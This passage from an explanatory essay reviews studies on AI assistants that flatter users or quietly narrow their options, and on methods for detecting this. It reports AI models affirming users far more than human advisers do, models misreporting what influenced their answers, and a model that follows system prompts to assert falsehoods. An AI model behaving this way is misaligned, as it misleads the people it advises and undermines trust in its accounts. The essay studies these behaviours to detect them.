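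The logs show that people's topics followed the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics and found that people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Seeing suggestions on a topic predicted writing about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted word for word. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so they probably spent much of the saved time judging suggestions.

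This study also comes closer than the others to measuring narrowing. When the researchers plotted every sentence by meaning, each group with an assistant covered a smaller part of the map than the group without one. The map reduces many dimensions of meaning to two, so its areas are only a rough guide. Both assistants were also instructed to take a side. Still, the result shows that an assistant can broaden one person's thinking while narrowing a group's. One interviewee said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, but if the assistant gives everyone the same extra topic, the group may cover less ground.

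### Do warnings help?

A warning should help if people simply don't know that assistants can distort what they say. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this with political opinions in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion.

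Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. But to readers who didn't know where the paragraphs came from, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100. The writers liked the idea of seeming clearer, but most didn't want to seem more extreme.

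The researchers then recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a version. One warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. No warning reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. They think people may accept some distortion in return for clearer and more confident prose. That is plausible, but a writer could also believe the warning in general and think her own paragraph was fine. The warning didn't show how extreme that paragraph would look to readers, so showing her a reader's rating would be a stronger test.

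Changing the AI's output worked better than warning people. In another study, researchers generated several drafts and used a trained model to pick the one likely to exaggerate the writer's stance least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen drafts also made them seem less clear and confident. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect.

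These studies measure how readers see writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. They also measure distortion against the paragraph each person wrote unaided, but someone with strong views who writes hesitantly might come across more accurately in the AI's version. The studies are good evidence that people approve text that changes how they come across, including in ways they say they dislike, but the studies don't show that people misjudge their own independence.

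Other evidence on warnings is also discouraging. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, warning readers and labelling the sponsored books made little difference. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, warnings helped a great deal, but the simulated users knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, which a pop-up doesn't teach real users.

Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler disclosure in the version of their study published in Science in 2026. They showed people replies to a personal dilemma and said that either a human or an AI had written them. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but sycophantic replies affected their judgement just as much. People can know that an adviser is an AI without knowing that it tends to agree with its users. The researchers suggest warning people about sycophancy itself, but they didn't test such a warning.

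### When the adviser seems fair

Steering is harder to notice when people think their adviser is impartial, and some follow advice even when they know it comes from a chatbot. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had answered inconsistently, so they could show some people an argument for the sacrifice and others an argument against. The advice influenced people's moral judgements even when they knew its source, and they underestimated its influence.

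Cheng and colleagues studied more personal questions. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chat, so it can't show how many people sycophancy moved from where they would have been alone. The one-point gap could mean that the agreeable chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. This matters for hidden narrowing because a reply can seem to endorse a plan just by helping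 with it.

According to the Science article, participants "frequently" described the sycophantic assistant as objective, fair or honest. The count in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues doesn't support that word. Only 7% of people's written reflections on the sycophantic AI mentioned objectivity or something similar, compared with 8% for the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody asked these people directly whether the AI was objective, so more of them may have thought so. The more interesting result is that people described a chatbot told to take the user's side as objective about as often as one told to oppose the user.

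In the experiment that varied the supposed author, the researchers asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who rated the adviser as more objective. But they gave those ratings after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

The study's most quoted number is easy to misread. The article reports that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes this as "49 percent more likely". The preprint's tables for general advice questions show that the figure must be in percentage points. Among replies with a clear verdict, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 77–94% of the time, averaging about 87%. The models therefore affirmed users more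 than twice as often as humans did, a gap of 48 points. A rate only 49% higher than the human rate would have been about 58%.

These rates exclude replies without a clear verdict, which were the majority for humans and for every model. Across all replies, the models explicitly affirmed users about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for humans, and explicitly disapproved only 3% of the time, compared with 19%. So assistants differ from human advisers at least as much in how rarely they object as in how often they approve. A user may recognise praise and discount it, but she could easily overlook an objection the assistant never raised.

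Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured people's opinions before the conversation and how biased the chatbot seemed to them. The researchers asked people how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were, then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their beliefs or one that challenged them (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable one did the opposite. The study was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it.

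People considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, although both were told to take a side. This fits the 2023 writing experiment, where people noticed the assistant's slant three times as often when it went against their own view. People seem to detect bias partly by checking whether they disagree. If so, sycophancy removes one of their best clues. The woman is leaning towards accepting, so the assistant's list of three ways to accept looks helpful to her. If she were leaning towards declining, the same list would probably make her suspicious at once.

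However, noticing an assistant's slant is different from recognising its influence. In the writing experiment, people whose view the assistant supported were less likely to notice the slant but more likely to say that the assistant had affected their argument. They accepted more of its suggestions, so they had more influence to report. People may also find it easier to admit being influenced by an assistant that agrees with them than by one that disagrees.

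### What people recognise as manipulation

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios, with one reply in each pair containing a manipulative pattern and the other neutral. People readily objected when a chatbot pretended to be an authority, pried into private matters, seemed to have something to sell or agreed with the user without giving reasons. They more often missed or excused politeness, flattery and long-windedness, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. The phrases that worry Tuor, which credit users with the assistant's ideas, could easily pass as politeness too.

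Most people resisted the patterns they noticed and considered deceptive, but some accepted or even preferred them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. A person can therefore know that an assistant is flattering her and still want the flattery. Her choice might be unwise, but she wouldn't be mistaken about her independence in the sense measured here.

The participants also saw a neutral reply beside each manipulative one, which ordinary users don't. They would probably recognise less of the manipulation in everyday use. The comparison would be even more important for spotting a missing option, because nothing on the screen shows that it was left out. The woman would be much more likely to notice that her reply left out declining if she could see another reply that included it.

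### Influence, awareness and the options on offer

| Study | Did it measure actual influence? | Did it measure what people perceived? | Did it vary the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Yes, on essays and opinions | Yes, both slant and influence | No, only the side the suggestions took |
| Bhat and colleagues | Yes, on topics in the logs | Yes, but in interviews with other people | Partly, since topics differed with the assistant's side |
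| Röttger and colleagues | Only on how readers saw the writers | Partly, through whether writers felt the text reflected their opinion | No |
| Krügel and colleagues | Yes, on moral judgements | Yes, influence | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, but only between agreeable and critical replies | Partly, through trust and objectivity | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | Yes, on attitudes | Yes, the chatbot's bias | No |
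| Shi and colleagues | No | Yes, recognition of manipulation | No |

Of these studies, only those by Jakesch and colleagues and by Krügel and colleagues measured both how much participants were influenced and how much they thought they were. There is good evidence that people overlook slant, especially when it favours their own view, and some evidence that they underestimate its effect on them. It is a reasonable guess that they also underestimate the effect of a missing option, but none of these studies changed which options an assistant listed while keeping everything else the same.

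To measure the effect of leaving options out, a study would need to compare two groups that both get advice. Comparing advised people with people who decide alone would also pick up the other ways an assistant can influence a choice. Suppose one group with job offers gets three ways of accepting, and the other gets all six options, including alternatives to accepting, in the same tone and detail. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second choose something other than accepting, the shorter list changed at least 15 choices in 100.

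Asking the first group about the effect is harder, because people can't say whether they would have chosen an option they have never thought of, and naming the option would reveal it. The researchers could instead ask each person to estimate the percent chance that a longer list would have changed her choice. If the average answer were 3%, people would be underestimating the effect of the missing options by at least 12 percentage points.

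## How hidden narrowing can be detected

A reply that leaves out an option can still look complete, and users are poor judges of how much a reply influenced them. To detect narrowing, someone has to compare the reply with something else, such as the reply to a slightly different prompt or a list of options that other people drew up.

### Changing only the user's leaning

Mirrored prompts are two prompts that differ only in the user's stated leaning or side. To test an assistant on the job offer, a researcher could describe the offer once, add "I'm leaning towards accepting" to one copy and "I'm leaning towards declining" to another, and send each copy many times in new conversations. Only the leaning differs, so any consistent difference between the two sets of replies must come from it. The researcher doesn't need to know which job would suit the user better, so the method works for questions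 without a right answer.

A third copy with no stated leaning makes the difference easier to interpret. If the assistant mentions declining in its neutral replies but not in its replies to the keen user, it has dropped an option it would otherwise have raised. *SyPS* (2026) uses this kind of neutral baseline to measure how much sycophancy changes when the user declares complete confidence or pleads for validation, or when the prompt discourages sycophancy.

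*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used matched prompts to find out what provokes sycophancy. The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people could disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They had a language model turn each question into ten statements, half affirming the claim and half denying it. Some were plain assertions, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or the same phrases about "the user".

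GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each. Two models then scored every reply from 0 to 15 for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Dubois and colleagues reported that replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose as the user sounded more certain, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

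If 24 percentage points means 24% of the 15-point scale, the gap is 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1 across all conditions. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. Part of the gap also follows from the comparison itself, because a plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. But that can't explain why "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe".

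None of the five signs is about missing options. A reply that listed three ways of accepting the job in a neutral tone would probably score close to zero. Mirrored prompts can still reveal this narrowing, but only if the researcher compares the options in the replies as well as how agreeable the replies sound.

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether turning the user's statement into a question before answering it would reduce sycophancy. On their statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, answers to unchanged statements scored 1.13. The score fell to 0.51 when they told the model not to be sycophantic, and to 0.16 when they told it to rephrase the statement as a question first. It fell furthest, to −0.55, when a separate model did the rephrasing, so the answering model saw only the question.

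*SWAY* (2026), which also measures sycophancy by changing the user's stance, found that directly telling models not to be sycophantic had very uneven effects and made some more sycophantic. Having the models reason about the opposite case brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them, but Claude Haiku, which already leaned slightly against the user, moved further in that direction. An assistant that overcorrects might leave out good ways of accepting whenever a user sounds keen, so researchers should look for missing options on both sides.

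Tests with a single reply also miss changes that build up during a conversation. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) therefore tests models over several rounds of follow-up messages and records after each round whether the answer has changed. A researcher could do the same with the job offer by sending identical follow-ups in the keen user's and the reluctant user's conversations, then comparing which options are still under discussion after five rounds.

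Mirrored prompts can't reveal an option that the assistant omits for everyone, no matter how many rounds are run. If the assistant never mentions renegotiating the current job, the two sets of replies will match on that point.

### What the political audits measure

The largest published tests with mirrored prompts concern politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making similar requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defended one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points would score badly. The grader also recorded refusals and whether each reply acknowledged opposing views.

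Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%. Anthropic still tests for even-handedness before release, and its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on it.

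An assistant can score high on even-handedness without showing each user the full range of options. In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies, the highest rate of the six models. Many of the one-sided replies were appropriate, because the prompts included requests for persuasive essays. But suppose an assistant gives a user who is keen on a job three detailed ways to accept it, and gives a reluctant user three equally detailed ways to decline. The two replies would look even-handed when compared, although the assistant had narrowed both users' choices.

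The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they overlook the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that makes this mistake could easily miss an omission in a pleasantly worded reply.

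Researchers can also ask users how slanted the replies seem. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This method doesn't depend on an automated grader, but users can judge only the text they see, and they tend to overlook a slant that matches their own views.

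OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that checks for omissions more directly. It uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics each worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model grades the replies for five kinds of bias. One is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one side. This kind of bias, which is close to a definition of narrowing, was one of the three most common OpenAI found, along with stating political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's charged language.

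OpenAI reported little or no bias in replies to neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and moderate bias in replies to charged ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The company also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias.

That last figure covers all replies, most of which had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If, for illustration, one reply in 1,000 concerned a contested political question, 0.01% of all replies could be as many as 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The estimate also doesn't apply to advice about jobs, money or relationships.

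Omissions are also easier to detect in politics, because the sides are well known and OpenAI could take many of its topics from party platforms. No similar source lists what a person might do about a job offer, so researchers have to collect the options themselves.

### Counting options against a separate list

Option coverage compares a reply with a separately collected pool of reasonable options:

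option coverage = pooled options mentioned ÷ options in the pool

For the job offer, researchers could ask 30 people to write down everything the woman might reasonably do. The group should include careers advisers, managers, people who accepted a similar offer and people who turned one down. The researchers would merge the duplicates and fix the list before looking at any replies. Two people would then separately mark which options each reply mentions, and the researchers would check whether their marks agree.

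Suppose this produces 12 options. The assistant names 7 of them (58%) when the user states no leaning, and 4 (33%) when she leans towards accepting. The breakdown below adds a user who leans towards declining. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of option | In the pool | No leaning | Leaning towards accepting | Leaning towards declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept on some terms | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
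| Wait or find out more | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay or go elsewhere | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Option coverage | | 58% | 33% | 33% |

Both users with a leaning get the same coverage but lose different options. The keen user still sees as many ways of accepting as before, but no way of staying. The reluctant user loses two ways of accepting but keeps both alternatives to the job. This pattern suggests sycophancy, since a sponsor's influence would probably push both users in the same direction.

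One reply to each prompt wouldn't be enough to establish any of this. Suppose each of the 12 options has an independent 46% chance of appearing in any reply, whatever the user says. The number of options in two replies would then differ by three or more about 30% of the time. With 20 replies to each prompt, a difference of three in the average number of options would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

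The pool of options is the weakest part of the method. If another language model compiles it, it may leave out the same options as the replies do, and coverage will look too high. A pool from 30 people in similar careers could also have gaps. If the assistant suggests something sensible that the pool lacks, the researchers should add it and score every reply again.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one option. If they counted the four ways of accepting as one, the pool would shrink to 9. Coverage would then be 56% with no leaning and 22% with a leaning towards accepting, a drop of 33 percentage points instead of 25. Neither grouping is wrong, so researchers should choose one in advance or report whether the result holds under both.

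Counting every option equally is also questionable, because declining the job probably matters more to most people than asking to meet the new team. Researchers could weight each option by the share of people in a similar position who say they would seriously consider it. Suppose declining and renegotiating each count three times as much as any other option, and the assistant mentions these two only when the user expresses no leaning. The pool is then worth 16 points. Coverage is 69% without a leaning and 25% with a leaning towards accepting, so the narrowing looks more serious than in the unweighted count. But weights based on averages may not reflect what matters to a particular user.

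Low coverage isn't a fault in itself, because a reply with room for three options can cover at most 25% of this pool, and those three may be well chosen. Researchers should therefore compare replies of similar length and look at how coverage changes with the user's leaning, rather than penalize an assistant for covering less than 100%. They should also record whether the assistant says its list is partial, since a statement like "I've only covered ways of accepting" discloses the narrowing even though it doesn't raise coverage.

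### Showing people what the assistant left out

The share of options an assistant mentions can't show whether anyone wanted the missing ones. An assistant could mention 11 of 12 options and omit the one a fifth of users would have chosen, or mention only 4 and omit nothing anyone cared about. A stronger test, suggested earlier, is to show people the omitted options after they have decided and count how many switch.

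One group sees the options the assistant omitted, while a comparison group gets a reminder of options the assistant had already mentioned. If 18% of 200 people in the first group switch choices, and 6% of 200 in the comparison group do, the omissions account for about 12 switches per 100 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18.

The count could still be too low because people often stick with a choice they have already made. Someone who has spent ten minutes comparing ways of accepting may not want to start again. An omitted option can also matter without changing the decision, so researchers could record the terms people ask for as well as their choice.

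The count could also be too high if the choice is imaginary, because switching then has no consequences. The most convincing version would use real decisions that people can still reverse, such as which course to take next term.

### What conversation logs can show

Researchers choose the questions used in experiments and audits, whereas logs record what people actually ask and how assistants reply. AI companies have enormous numbers of these logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

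The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The researchers couldn't observe people's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this with visiting a doctor, who controls access to treatment and shapes how a patient understands her illness. The visit has the potential to disempower the patient, but it doesn't if the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interests.

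The analysis used AI models throughout, partly to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. A further step grouped similar conversations and summarised the groups.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe form, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

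The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and none of distorted value judgements. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

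The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise rates. Other assistants may also behave differently and attract different users.

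The bigger problem for detecting hidden narrowing is the classifier's criteria. It gave high ratings for distorted actions when users handed over decisions with requests such as "what should I do", and for distorted beliefs when Claude confirmed delusions or made things up. The woman with the job offer asks for help, receives three sensible options and chooses for herself. Claude Opus 4.5 might well have rated her conversation "none" or "mild", because she appears to keep authority over the decision. The rate of hidden narrowing could therefore be much higher or lower than these rates.

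Researchers also can't tell from logs what a user would otherwise have thought. If the woman never mentions declining, she may have ruled it out last week, or the list may have made her stop thinking of it. Looking for regret doesn't help either, because she can't regret missing an option she still doesn't know about. In the cases where users had adopted distorted beliefs, most kept believing them.

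User ratings are an equally poor guide. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average only when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, and those signs often included regret.

Logs would be more useful if combined with mirrored prompts. With suitable privacy protection, researchers could take the opening messages of real requests for advice, remove or reverse the user's stated leaning, and send the new versions to the same assistant. They could then measure how the range of options it offers changes. This would show what the assistant would have said if the user had sounded less keen, though not what the user would have thought alone.

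### Checks a user can make

The simplest check is for users to write down their options before asking the assistant, which takes only two minutes. If a user's list includes declining and the reply doesn't mention it, the user can see that an option is missing. The list also helps users remember the options they already had in mind, though it can't reveal ones they haven't thought of.

Some evidence supports thinking about a task before consulting an AI. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites research by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model could anchor the information and positions that people went on to consider. Starting the task alone could improve critical thinking if people had enough time. The paper also cites a study by Choi and colleagues of experts who were labelling data. With a model's suggestions,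 the experts worked more than twice as fast but overlooked several rare and important concepts. Overlooking a concept is similar to missing an option, although labelling data isn't much like choosing a job.

A chatbot could also make people think before it answers. Chen and Gero tested this as one of six "design frictions", deliberate obstacles that slow down or redirect the use of a product. In their "User Echo" design, people had to draft their own answer before the chatbot would comment on it and add ideas. Another design answered only with questions. The others required prompts of at least 20 words, limited replies to one sentence, blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys, or hid it again after 15 seconds.

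Twenty-four people did short writing tasks with these designs and with an ordinary chatbot. All six frictions made the tasks longer and more demanding, and increased people's sense that the writing was their own. The effects on what people remembered were less consistent. Chen and Gero conclude that friction helps when people put the extra effort into the task, but hinders them when they have to put it into managing the interface.

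Having to hold down four keys doesn't give people more options, yet it also made them feel that the work was more their own. Friction could therefore make users feel more independent while leaving their choices as narrow as before. Requiring longer prompts might even make the narrowing worse, because users who have to write more are more likely to reveal which way they are leaning. Of the six designs, drafting an answer first looks the most promising, but the study didn't count how many options people considered.

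The woman can also ask again with the opposite leaning, by starting a new conversation with any stored memory switched off and sending the same message, but with "I'm leaning towards declining". An option that appears in only one of the two replies deserves a closer look. She should also ask once without stating a leaning. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of research by Dubois and colleagues, similarly advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it.

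As the institute acknowledges, the evidence for that advice comes from single replies to artificial prompts. A question can also still be too narrow. "Should I ask for a later start date?" states no belief, but it assumes that she is taking the job. "What could I do about this offer?" leaves more options open. Since replies vary by chance, it is safer to combine the options from all three conversations than to judge the assistant by one difference. Adding "don't be sycophantic" is a weaker substitute because that instruction worked inconsistently in the tests.

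The woman can also ask the assistant what it left out. This can help, since the rarer metaphors for time in Schaeffer and colleagues' research came mostly from replies that offered several metaphors. A specific request will probably work better than a general one. She could ask for five things that someone who wanted to stay in her job would consider.

The assistant's answer is much less reliable as an account of what it did. It has no record of the options it rejected unless it wrote some down while preparing the reply. It produces a new list, which may have the same gaps as the old one. Its explanation for an omission may also be wrong, since most models in Zhou and colleagues' test usually failed to acknowledge a suggestion that had changed their answer. If the woman asks whether her leaning affected the list, "no" is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

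Instructions the user can't see may also affect the assistant's answer. Companies that build products on a model can give it a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent models to follow system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. If a recruitment company told its assistant to say it had covered every option, a model with this weakness might comply even if it hadn't, especially if it judged the stakes of a job offer to be low.

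The way a user asks an assistant about missing options can also distort its answer. "You haven't missed anything, have you?" encourages it to reassure her, while "I know you're hiding something" may lead it to apologize and offer a few poor options. She can judge any new option on its merits, wherever it came from, but she shouldn't rely on an assurance that nothing is missing, because she can't judge that the same way.

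The best way to find options that the assistant never mentions is to compare its suggestions with those from other sources. A second assistant is quick to try but may have the same gaps. A friend in another line of work, a former employee of the new company or someone who turned down a similar offer is more likely to add something. It helps to choose people whose interests differ, since everyone has leanings and a recruiter, for example, will rarely suggest staying put. It also helps if the woman asks what they would consider before she shows them the assistant's list, because otherwise they may discuss only the options on it, such as different start dates.
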